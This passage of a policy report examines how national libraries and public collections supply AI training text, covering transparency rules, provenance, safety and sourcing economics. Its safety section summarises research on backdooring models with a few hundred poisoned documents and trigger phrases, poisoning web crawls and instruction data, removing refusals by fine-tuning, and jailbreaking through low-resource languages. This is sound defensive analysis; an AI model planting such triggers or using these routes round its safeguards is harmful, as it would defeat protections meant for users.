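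The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, and contacted developers that had published no summary. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

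By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. In August the only summary it had found from a Chinese developer was MiniMax's, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published theirs. The list of models without a summary had also grown, from 20 to 46, probably in part because the lab had checked more models.

The quality of the summaries seems to have improved much less. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ for both. Twenty-seven of the 64 summaries scored D+ or lower for usefulness.

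Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the method behind these grades in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The grades reflect the lab's reading of the law, and the Commission has not ruled that a summary with a C breaks it, but anyone can easily check the omissions. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare data disclosure rules with nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The template is an example, because a size range for "text" is of no use to the novelist.

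### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The EU's form covers only one kind of disclosure. Wan and colleagues published the latest edition of their index in December 2025. It scores companies on 100 indicators, 20 of them about data. Of those 20, twelve cover how a company acquired its data, three how it processed the data, and five the data's properties. Companies averaged 31 per cent on acquisition and 15 per cent on properties.

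Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Some of the fall comes from stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. Thirty per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open weights. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics.

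IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, but AIAL could not find EU summaries for IBM's Granite 4.0 H, 4.1 or 4.2 models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. If the lab is right about IBM, a company can tell researchers a great deal about its data without publishing an EU summary, so neither measure alone shows how much a company discloses.

The index doesn't score public bodies. Its five indicators on data properties cover size, languages, subject areas, outside access to the data, and whether others could reproduce the dataset. Norway's Borealis 2 would probably meet the indicators for size and languages but fail those for access and reproduction because its newspaper data has to stay private.

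### Where the public models stand

The table places several models on the five-level scale. The placements for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on AIAL's account of their EU summaries, and the others mainly on the builders' own papers and model cards. The last column covers the model each builder started from, if any.

| Model | Disclosure of the builder's own training text | Disclosure of the starting model's text |
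|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Summary by category | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Summary by category | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Summary by category | – |
| Borealis 2 (Norway) | List of sources, with word counts | Gemma 4: summary by category |
| KB-Whisper (Sweden) | List of sources, with hours; full data for the parliamentary recordings | Whisper: summary by category |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Full text | – |
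| Comma (Common Pile) | Full text, with licence information | – |
| Danish Foundation Models, 2025 release | Full text | Comma: full text |

The builders of every public model in the table disclose more about the text they chose than the builders of the commercial models do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the Swiss consortium released weights, data and training code. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

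The lab's grades follow the same pattern, with exceptions. Only seven summaries got an A+ for usefulness, and they came from Pleias, the Swiss Apertus project, the French project OpenLLM France and Bria AI, a commercial developer of image models. PLLuM, from Poland's digital ministry, got a C+, the same as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A developer's confidence in its legal position may matter more than whether it is a public body. Pleias uses only open and public domain text, Bria trains on licensed pictures, and the Apertus team removed pages from sites that had opted out.

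The Norwegian and Swedish models appear on neither of the lab's lists. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that adapts someone else's model must describe its training data only if the change is large, and then only the new data. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose. The two libraries therefore seem to have documented their sources without the AI Act requiring it.

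### What a catalogue adds to a web crawl

The text of a passage alone doesn't identify its source. A web crawl stores a page's text, address and time of capture, but the address rarely shows who wrote the text, when it first appeared, or whether the site had the right to publish it. A librarian records a book's author, title, edition, publisher and date, and the scans of Harvard's books also have a rights status in HathiTrust's database. Cargnelutti and colleagues put the prefix "gen" on every field that software produced, such as the estimated subject, so that users can distinguish those fields from librarians' records.

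Suppose a chatbot, writing like a Victorian physician, recommends bleeding a patient with pneumonia. Its developer has said that it trained the chatbot on Harvard's release, and an auditor wants to know whether the advice came from there.

1. She searches the dataset for a distinctive run of words from the answer. OCR errors can hide a match, so she tries several phrases in both the original and the repaired text.
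2. A match gives her a volume's barcode, along with its title, author and date. The dataset also lists likely duplicates, so she checks those volumes too.
3. With the barcode she finds the book in HathiTrust, where she can compare the text with the scanned page and look up the rights status. Harvard's catalogue gives her the edition and publisher, and the library has the printed book.
4. The developer can then remove the volume, or use the date and subject fields to find every medical book of the same period.

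The match doesn't prove that the model learned the advice from this book, since other books and websites may quote it. But the auditor now knows what the text is and how old it is. In a web crawl, she might have found only a forum post that copied the passage without naming the book.

She could not run the same search on GPT-6 Astra's training data, because OpenAI has not published the text. For Borealis 2, she could see from the model card that 0.4 billion words came from the library's scanned books, but she would have to ask the library to search them. Its staff could do so, which is close to how News Media Europe wants companies to respond to requests.

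Catalogues have gaps too. The Harvard team could extract a usable date for only 68 per cent of the collection. Some records have entries such as "18uu", meaning the cataloguer knew only the century. For periodicals, the date fields tend to cover the whole life of the publication, so the team left them out. Catalogues also describe whole volumes rather than individual passages, so the record for an anthology by forty authors may list only a few of them.

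### Why deposited works stay private

The models with the most open data use little or nothing that libraries hold through legal deposit. Apertus was trained almost entirely on web crawls, and Comma on openly licensed and public domain text. Deposit libraries are most distinctive for their recent published work, which they may be able to train on but usually can't pass to others, so the more of it a builder uses, the less of its corpus it can publish. Norway's licensed newspapers and Sweden's deposited works both stay private for this reason.

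The Mímir experiment shows that even permission to publish can become narrower. The team never planned to release the models it had trained on publishers' books and newspapers. It did plan to release the base corpus and base models because, according to de la Rosa and colleagues, every text in that corpus came with permission to redistribute it. Some of these permissions were agreements for "language technology use", and newspapers covered by them were already in an earlier dataset, the Norwegian Colossal Corpus.

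Some rights holders reopened these agreements after seeing the experiment's results. Publishers' text had improved a Norwegian model, so owners had a new reason to stop giving the text away.

The "core" models that the team released instead scored about as well, so users lost little. Researchers lost more, because the team published detailed scores for every task but nobody outside the project can run the models that produced them. If the library had released the corpus before it shared the results, it could not have recalled the copies. Other libraries may conclude that they should get permissions that explicitly mention generative AI before they promise to publish anything.

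A deposit library could publish the catalogue record of every book in its training corpus, so that authors could look up their own work, because copyright protects a novel's text but not the fact that a library trained on it. Norway's model card gives only word totals for its licensed newspapers, although the library must know which titles are included, since publishers can withdraw them. A full list might prompt more withdrawals or demands for payment, but it would let rights holders check that the library had respected their choices.

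Several Swedish universities told Kungliga biblioteket, the national library, that they want standard documentation of a model's training data, known weaknesses, test methods and any later training. They accept that outsiders can't always rebuild a large model from scratch and would settle for being able to trace data and versions. The library agrees that users need documentation, including a description of the data. But in its formal proposal to the government, it asks only that publicly funded models have open weights and documented interfaces for further training, and does not mention publishing a list of training sources.

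### What a warm start brings in

A library that starts from another developer's model also inherits training text that it can't describe. Norway lists the sources of Aurora, the corpus it used to train Gemma 4 further. For Google's earlier training text, readers have only Google's EU summary, which AIAL graded C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. AIAL also criticises Google for issuing one summary for a whole family of models even when the models differ significantly.

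If Borealis 2 gave the Victorian advice on pneumonia, the auditor might ask the library to search Aurora. If the search found nothing, she would learn only that the passage probably came from Google's training text, which she can't inspect. The Swedish speech model has the same weakness, because OpenAI published how many hours of each language it used to train Whisper but not the recordings.

Undisclosed training text also makes experiments harder to interpret, as Mímir's team found after starting from Mistral 7B. Denmark's project avoided these problems by starting from Comma, and the University of Oslo's NorOLMo did so by starting from OLMo 2. Comparing NorOLMo with Borealis on the same Norwegian tests would help show how much quality a country gives up by insisting on a starting model it can inspect.

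## Whether public collections make models safer

Library text could make a model safer in some ways and more harmful in others. Old books are hard for an attacker to tamper with, but many contain racism and obsolete medicine, and some archive files contain private information about living people. An auditor who traces a chatbot's bad advice to a Victorian textbook can explain the mistake, but this does not prevent it.

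### Planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's corpus to poison it. If that were true, the largest models would be the hardest to attack. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

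A hundred poisoned documents were too few to reliably backdoor the models, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than two average Harvard volumes, and made up 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless effect, and the team did not test whether a planted behaviour survives realistic post-training, in which a model also learns to refuse harmful requests. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, adding a million library books to a web crawl does little to protect against whatever attackers planted in the crawl.

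Attackers can get text into web crawls without much difficulty. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in training data. Only 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments, and the usual quality filters removed most of those. An attacker could still add text to about 0.13 per cent of the crawl's documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a typical corpus. The researchers also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the preference, but instruction tuning reduced it, especially in the larger models.

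A library book reaches a corpus much more slowly. A publisher printed it, a library bought or received it, a cataloguer described it, and someone scanned it, often long before anyone had a reason to influence a language model. To add a forged volume, an attacker would have to place a physical book on the shelves or alter files on the library's or Google's systems. If staff discovered a forgery, the catalogue would help them find other items from the same source. None of these researchers tried to tamper with a library collection, so this advantage is inferred from how the books arrive, and nobody has measured it.

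The protection also depends on who can add items. The Internet Archive accepts uploads from the public, and it supplied most of the old Polish text in *Wieszcz-XIX*. Szymon Kocur, who built that corpus, checked nearly 4,000 of the archive's documents that did not come from Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions, and 27 were community uploads with no statement of rights. Nothing in the archive's date field showed that any of these 40 did not belong. Nobody has suggested that someone planted them, but an attacker could get text into a corpus the same way.

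Electronic deposit also makes it easier for an attacker to get text into a library's collection. Anyone can publish an e-book, and a library that has to collect everything will usually accept it. The attacker would at least leave a publisher's name and a delivery date, which a comment on a web page does not require.

Web archives have most of the web's weaknesses, because a library's crawler copies whatever a site shows on the day it visits. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a new owner of an expired address can change what developers later download. Others are snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, which a vandal can alter shortly before the copy is made. An archive that stores its own copies avoids the first problem but not the second. The capture dates are reliable, but nobody has checked the text.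 The archive can, however, compare captures from different years and look for passages that suddenly appeared.

The risk of poisoning therefore gives developers a reason to prefer scanned books to web pages, but only if the books replace the web pages. Borealis 2 and Apertus were still trained mostly on text from the web.

### Text from before generative AI

Libraries also hold a great deal of text written before chatbots existed. In Oehlschläger and Wenzel's collection, Melissa Terras argues that within two years a few generative AI tools "irrevocably polluted the online information environment" that people had spent three decades building. A developer who scrapes the web today will collect some of these tools' output, including its errors.

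Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when developers train each generation of models on the unfiltered output of the previous one, the models gradually lose rarer words and facts. Scans that Google made at Harvard in 2008 cannot contain model output. If a catalogue misdates a book by decades, the error hardly matters here as long as the library had the book before late 2022.

Commercial developers have other sources of older text, though. Common Crawl began in 2008, and anyone can download its early crawls. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, as Arcee did, and they select and check it in ways that were not part of the collapse experiments. For English, library books are therefore a convenient supply of human writing but far from the only one. These books matter more in languages with few early web pages.

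The advantage applies to what libraries already own. The Estonian library's estimate of AI-written books suggests that new deposits will need checking like any other recent text. Libraries can also add AI-written text when they use a language model to repair bad scans.

### Old prejudice and old science

Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users of Harvard's books to expect racism, sexism, colonial attitudes and inaccurate information. They left the text unaltered so that researchers could understand it in context, and they advise developers to choose training methods that account for offensive language. The warning also covers the catalogue, because some descriptions are decades old and cataloguers routinely copied racist titles and phrases from the books. Developers might use library metadata to filter out prejudice, but they cannot assume that the metadata is free of it. *Institutional Newspapers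 Pipeline* (2026), whose funders included Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, repeats most of this warning for a similar dataset of historical newspapers.

The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which were trained only on old text, reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913, 97.7 per cent of it from Harvard's release. They wanted a model with no information about later events, so that historians and social scientists can study how people saw the world at the time.

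That goal conflicts with ordinary safety training, which would teach the model modern values. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues limited every answer in their instruction tuning to words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Their tests cover the model's general ability and whether it knows about events after 1913. A historian may want an accurate picture of Edwardian opinion, but such a model is unsuitable for a public help desk.

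A general assistant is a different case, because old books would make up only a small part of its training data. Cargnelutti and colleagues planned to work with AI laboratories to study how their dataset affects models' output. Until someone publishes such a study, it is unclear how much a few per cent of old books changes the behaviour of a model trained mostly on modern text.

Developers built their usual toxicity filters for modern web pages, so the filters are less reliable on old books, especially where the text contains OCR errors. When Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested one on library text in *Toxicity of the Commons*, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to those with words such as "army" and "fear". Lists of banned words can also flag harmless text. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

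The team, most of whom worked at Pleias, built a replacement. They took two million passages from 13 library collections in nine languages and had Meta's Llama 3.1 score each one from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Four covered bias (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability), and the fifth covered violence. They had refined Llama's instructions using only 15 passages that people had scored.

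In every collection, at most 3 per cent of passages got the top score on any dimension. Generally fewer than 5 per cent scored above zero on each dimension except violence, where Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. These figures probably understate how much an ordinary reader would find offensive, because the scoring ignored slurs in order to detect biased ideas rather than particular words.

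Running Llama over a whole corpus would take too long, so the team trained a much smaller model, Celadon, to imitate its scores. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, compared with more than three hours for Llama. On disability it agreed with Llama 98.5 per cent of the time, but a program that always answered "zero" would do almost as well. On a weighted measure that corrects for this, Celadon scored between 70 and 75 per cent on all five dimensions. That is accurate enough to choose passages for review, but not to delete text automatically.

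The pipeline leaves passages with low scores unchanged. Llama writes a content warning for passages with moderate scores, explaining what is wrong with them, and rewrites the worst passages in a neutral form. Langlais and colleagues used Celadon to filter Common Corpus before releasing it.

Once a language model has rewritten a racist editorial to make it polite, the text is no longer evidence of what the newspaper printed. Arnett and colleagues tested only the classifier, so their results do not show that a model trained on the treated text behaves better. Celadon does not check for factual errors, so a confident recommendation to bleed a patient with pneumonia would pass with a score of zero. For outdated science, a developer would do better to use the catalogue's dates and subjects, for instance by adding a book's year of publication to the training text so that the model can learn that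 the advice is old.

### Dangerous knowledge

AI companies worry that accurate information in their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse such requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and people with access to the weights can quickly train the refusals away.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their pretraining data. They used fairly harmless biology exam questions as a stand-in for dangerous information. They first flagged documents in a web corpus that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist keywords. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the main corpus and 9.36 per cent of the documents used in a final phase of pretraining.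 In the looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and removed only 4.96 per cent. Classifying the documents took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. To imitate an attacker, the team trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They resisted this more than ten times as long as models given the best existing safeguards after training.

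O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker. They think finding good training text would be the greater obstacle, because the research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their filter also failed completely when the answer was in the prompt. A filtered model can still explain what it finds on the web or reads in a scientific paper that a user gives it.

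Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data works better as models grow. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and hid individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest filtered model knew as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had feared that a model must understand a danger in order to refuse.

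A library collection seems well suited to this kind of filtering because librarians have already sorted the books by date and subject. Harvard's old books, for example, predate modern genetics, so a developer hardly needs to filter them for it. They may still need a check for explosives and poisons, whose chemistry is often older. Their age also makes them useless for teaching a model modern biology.

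Subject headings have limited use for filtering, because most of Harvard's volumes have none and a heading describes the whole book. Dropping a textbook of 250,000 tokens because of one chapter is an extreme version of the document filtering that Rathi and Radford found inferior. A developer would still need software to read the text, as with web pages. Recent scientific books in a legal deposit collection would need the same care as recent scientific papers on the web.

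According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), very large datasets are hard to filter because filtering is costly and error-prone and can damage data quality. A library corpus is small enough to check thoroughly, but most of a competitive model's text would still come from elsewhere, and the developer would have to filter that too.

Filtering training data helps only when a builder trains a model from scratch. When Norway's library continues training Gemma 4, leaving a few books out of the Norwegian corpus will not remove what the model already learned in Google's training.

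Filtering can also conflict with openness. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had removed, in case someone used them for harm. If a public builder published its corpus both before and after filtering, anyone could compare the two and find the most dangerous documents. It could instead publish only the filtered version, with a description of the filter, and still disclose far more than commercial developers do.

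Removing toxic text from training data may not have the same effect as removing dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic material sometimes resisted attacks less well after safety training. They suspect that a model cannot state precise facts it never learned, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, Harvard's decision to keep offensive passages is easier to defend, and labelling them may be wiser than deleting them.

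### Personal information

A model that memorises passages can reveal the personal details in them, and it memorises repeated text most readily. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers took the usual precautions, removing duplicate and near-duplicate passages from the corpus and scrubbing sensitive personal details from all the pretraining text.

Developers working in small languages often repeat what little text they have during training, as Norway's library did with Nynorsk and Sámi. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise the text, and a person mentioned in a Skolt Sámi text may be easy to identify because the community is so small. The library could adopt the training method that the Apertus team used to suppress word-for-word recall.

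Most people named in library books face little privacy risk because the books are old, and nearly everyone named in a nineteenth-century volume is dead. But many of Harvard's volumes have no usable date, and Cargnelutti and colleagues leave users to check whether privacy law restricts what they do with the text. Recent newspapers are riskier because they name crime victims, defendants and witnesses who may have hoped that people would forget.

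State archives pose a greater privacy risk than web pages because their medical files and child protection reports may never have been public. A model that reproduced one could make it public for the first time. Software can find identity numbers and addresses, but it is much worse at detecting that a story about the only doctor in a village identifies someone. Deleting every name would also remove most of what a census return contains.

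Closure periods, which keep such files shut for decades, are therefore a more dependable safeguard than cleaning the text. Terras recommends "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", a rule from research data management designed to protect individuals. For an archive, this suggests training only on records that are safe to publish in full and letting people search the rest under supervision.

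### Safety training and testing

Models learn to decline harmful requests in post-training, not from a clean corpus, and commercial developers invest heavily in that stage. Beam's developers, for example, trained one model on safety examples and combined its behaviour with that of a second model trained for ability. Norway's library has not completed this kind of training for Borealis 2.

An attacker can also plant text in post-training data. Souly and colleagues added poisoned examples to the instruction data for a Llama model, which answered harmful questions when a trigger appeared and otherwise refused them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. A library whose own staff write the examples, as research assistants did for Norway's Mímir experiment, has more control over this data than one that downloads the examples or buys them from a contractor.

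The libraries and universities that build models have published little about how safe those models are. The Mímir tests covered fairness and truthfulness, but whether publishers' text improved the results depended on how the team combined the scores, so the tests don't clearly support the idea that professionally edited text makes a model fairer or more honest. The card for Borealis 2 reports no test scores, and Kandpal and colleagues compared their Comma models on ability. The Apertus team's measurements of word-for-word recall are among the few published results that bear directly on a safety problem.

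Swedish tools such as KB-Whisper need fewer tests with harmful requests because they don't answer questions. But a speech model that mishears a dialect might put false words into the transcript of a police interview, and an agency could judge that risk better from error rates for each dialect than from such tests.

Testing is hardest in small languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu, for which models had little training text. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79 per cent of the requests. Newer models are better protected, but a developer can find such gaps only by testing in the language concerned. Arnett and colleagues found that even fairly widely spoken European languages lacked lists of offensive words and good benchmarks.

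National libraries could help make models safer without training any themselves. Their staff know the language, its dialects and its history of insults, and could write test questions for any developer to use. A Norwegian or Sámi safety test would also improve commercial models, which are the ones most people in Norway will use. It would cost far less than a corpus, though the library would have to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on the answers.

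### Misuse of open weights

Public builders usually release open weights, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, block suspicious requests and close accounts, but a library can't do this for downloaded copies. Norway's NB-License forbids illegal use, but a licence is unlikely to deter criminals. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can undo most existing safeguards in open models within a few hundred steps of further training.

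The added risk from current library models is probably small, because most of them are weaker than open models that anyone can get. Someone who wants help with a crime gains little by choosing Borealis 2 over the Gemma 4 model it is based on, unless they want to write convincing fraudulent messages in Norwegian. The project aims to improve the model's Norwegian, so the library can't remove that risk by filtering. Banks and the police would have to deal with it, as they do with fraud written with commercial chatbots.

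The assessment would change if a public body trained a very capable model of its own, because it would then be responsible for what the model learned. Filtering the corpus before training would be one of the few safeguards likely to last after release. Apertus's builders could do this because they chose all the training text.

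## How public supply affects what commercial developers do

Commercial developers choose their own training text, as Apertus's builders did. A library can influence that choice only by offering text that makes another source no longer worth collecting.

### When public text replaces another source

A text's value to a developer depends on the data the developer already has, because a model learns little from training on the same facts again. The developer weighs this value against the cost of buying, scanning, downloading and cleaning the text, and against damages it may have to pay later. It can estimate this expected liability by multiplying the probability of having to pay by the likely amount.

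Call the source in question S. It might be a crawl of news sites or a set of pirated books. Let V(S) be the value, in money, that S adds to the data the developer already has. Let c be the cost of getting S, p the probability of having to pay damages, and D the damages. If no library offers anything, the developer takes S when

V(S) > c + pD

Now a library offers some text, P, free of charge. The developer takes it, since it costs almost nothing. S is then worth only what it adds to P, so the library's text replaces S only if

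V(S + P) − V(P) < c + pD < V(S)

The two ends differ by V(S) + V(P) − V(S + P), which measures how much the value of the two sources overlaps. If a model learns completely different things from each source, the difference is zero, and the library's text doesn't replace anything, however good it is.

Library text appeals to developers mainly because they don't already have it. Common Corpus shares few pages with the large websites that Langlais and colleagues compared it with, but page overlap is only a rough guide to how much new information it offers, since two different textbooks can teach the same chemistry.

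In the Norwegian Mímir experiment, publishers' text clearly improved a model trained from scratch but hardly changed one built on Mistral's weights. How much new text helps therefore depends heavily on the data a model has already been trained on.

Liability for past copying gives a developer no reason to switch to a public source, because switching does not remove that liability. If a company pirated a novel in 2022, the author can sue over that copy whether or not the company trains on it again. A new public source therefore has the most influence on developers that have not yet built their book collections.

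### What one book costs a developer

The table compares ways to obtain one recent book of 80,000 words (about 100,000 tokens, or 300 pages). The free dataset is included for comparison, since it contains only old books.

| Route | Cost of the text | Paid to author and publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Free dataset of old books | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Second-hand copy, cut up and scanned | About $20 (a guess) | Nothing |
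| Scan that leaves a library's copy intact | About $30 | Nothing |
| Licence at Norway's newspaper rate | $40 to $100 a year | All of it |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 for three years | All of it |
| Pirated copy, at the *Bartz* settlement's rate | $3,000 per book covered, or about $210 per copy downloaded | All of it, less legal fees |

Judge Alsup wrote in his *Bartz* ruling that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of printed books, many of them used. That could be a few dollars or a few tens of dollars a copy, and the estimate of $20 includes some allowance for cutting and scanning. The estimate for a library scan uses the Internet Archive's price of ten cents a page.

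Norway's annual payment comes to about 13 kroner per thousand newspaper words in Borealis 2, or 5 kroner if spread over the 9 billion newspaper words the Mímir team had. At these rates, and about ten kroner to the dollar, an 80,000-word book would cost between $40 and $100 a year. This is a rough proxy for what a company would pay, because books differ from newspapers and the buyer was a government that wanted publishers' goodwill.

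In late 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal that paid $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Press reports named Microsoft as the buyer. The New Publishing Standard, a trade blog, called the author's $2,500 "serious money", given that the median British author earns £7,000 a year.

The settlement's $3,000 per book applies only to the books it covered. The same money comes to about $210 per copy when spread over every copy Anthropic had downloaded, many of which were duplicates or books without the required registration.

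A licence can therefore cost a company more per book than a record settlement over pirated books did, and both cost far more than a used paperback. Licences also take time to arrange. In Norway, the government gave its first mandate in late 2023, the parties agreed on principles a year later, and formal negotiations began in early 2025 (Brygfjeld 2025). The parties did not sign the newspaper agreement until that December.

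### A million recent books

Suppose a million recent books are worth $100 million to a company. Meta's managers discussed a licensing budget of up to that size, so the figure is not absurd.

Buying and scanning the books costs $20 million and leaves a gain of $80 million. Pirating them costs almost nothing at first. If the company were certain of a bill like Anthropic's, it would have to pay $210 million and would not pirate the books. But if the probability of such a bill is below about one in ten, the expected bill is under $20 million, and piracy looks cheaper than buying.

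Now suppose Harvard releases a million old books, worth $10 million on their own and $108 million together with the recent books. The recent books still add $98 million, far more than they cost, so the company takes both. Harvard's books would replace the purchase only if the recent ones cost between $98 million and $100 million. They don't affect the choice between buying the recent books and pirating them.

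The result changes if a library can offer the same recent books. If errors in the library's scans reduce their value to $90 million, the company's own clean scans would add $10 million and cost $20 million, so it would stop buying books. The values of the library text are invented, but the conclusion depends mainly on whether the library has the books the company wants. Copyright usually stops libraries from supplying recent books.

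### From pirate sites to second-hand bookshops

Anthropic behaved much as this calculation predicts. According to Judge Alsup's ruling, it became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships from Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to a few publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and then bought printed books in bulk. Public domain books were free to download from Project Gutenberg and the Internet Archive, but they could not replace recent ones. Langlais and colleagues report that Anthropic has also used Common Corpus, so it seems to have added public text as well.

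Legal risk therefore improved the company's own record of where its books came from, without making it publish that record.

Others seem to have followed. NL Times' *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (2026) reports that second-hand booksellers across Europe were worried about AI companies buying large numbers of obscure books. According to SmarterArticles, a Dutch bookseller was sent a list of academic books by 2077AI, which presents itself as a non-profit in Singapore that builds open datasets. Nobody has confirmed that the request was for AI training, but if it was, even a supplier of open data preferred recent monographs to free old books.

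It is unclear how much further the legal risk will push developers, because courts have not decided most of the cases. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked a federal judge to rule in its favour, arguing that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs repeated text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. Such figures concern the model's output, so they have no bearing on how a company obtained its books, which was the source of Anthropic's costs.

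### OpenAI and the Bodleian

The best-documented case of a commercial developer taking text from a major library is OpenAI's partnership with Oxford, whose Bodleian Libraries hold about 14 million printed items. The Bodleian Libraries announced the five-year partnership on 4 March 2025 in *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*. OpenAI would fund research grants, 3,000 academics and staff would get a version of ChatGPT made for universities, and a pilot project would digitise public domain material that had not been online before. The first collection was 3,500 dissertations dating from 1498 to 1884, which students and researchers anywhere would be able to search and read. The announcement didn't mention training models.

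Oxford was one of 15 research institutions in a consortium called NextGenAI. OpenAI gave the group $50 million that year, according to Fortune (2025).

According to Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* page, OpenAI paid for new equipment, which staff tested in the library's imaging studio and in its storage facility at Swindon, where they scanned thousands of books. In the studio they took about 125,000 images of the dissertations and 429,000 of the handwritten catalogue cards that readers use to find them. They compared traditional OCR with models such as ChatGPT, and tested whether AI could turn the cards into catalogue records. They left out books still in copyright. The page describes the dissertations as nineteenth- and twentieth-century theses, which doesn't match the dates in the announcement. A twentieth-century thesis could still be in copyright in Britain.

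In September 2026 The Guardian reported on internal documents about the project. One of them stated that the digitised material "has been used to populate the OpenAI training set", according to The News International's account of the story, *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). Some staff, including members of the Bodleian's governance committee, worried about the risk to the library's reputation.

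Oxford denied hiding the training from staff or the public. Its spokesperson said the material was "modest in scale, out of copyright" and that OpenAI's use was not exclusive. The spokesperson added that the library kept the right to publish the scans and would start doing so within months. OpenAI's spokesperson argued that a technology with more than a billion users should reflect different cultures and histories.

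Oxford is right about the scale. If each image shows one page as long as an average Harvard page, the dissertations contain about 80 million tokens, as much as 320 Harvard volumes and roughly 1/400,000 of the corpus that DeepSeek used. Scanning them at ten cents an image would cost $12,500. Even several thousand books from Swindon would add only around a billion tokens. The text alone can hardly explain a five-year deal. OpenAI also gained 3,000 users at a famous university and an association with its library, and Terras's term "library-washing" fits that part of the deal.

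Oxford's legal position also looks sound. Anyone may train on a public domain thesis, and the university can give others whatever it gave OpenAI. But a non-exclusive deal can give one company a head start. OpenAI had the scans in its training set while the library was still preparing to put them online.

The case is discouraging for openness about data provenance. OpenAI had good reason to disclose that it trained on the Bodleian's scans, which carried almost no legal risk and made the company look good, but the public learned of it from leaked documents. Nothing suggests that having the scans led OpenAI to stop using any other source.

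Bodleian Libraries (2026) adopted an AI policy on 29 September, a few days after the story. The policy followed a long consultation, so the library must have begun work on it before the story appeared. In it, the library promises clear information about how it lets others use its collections, and due diligence on significant AI partners. If the policy had applied in March 2025, the announcement would have had to mention training.

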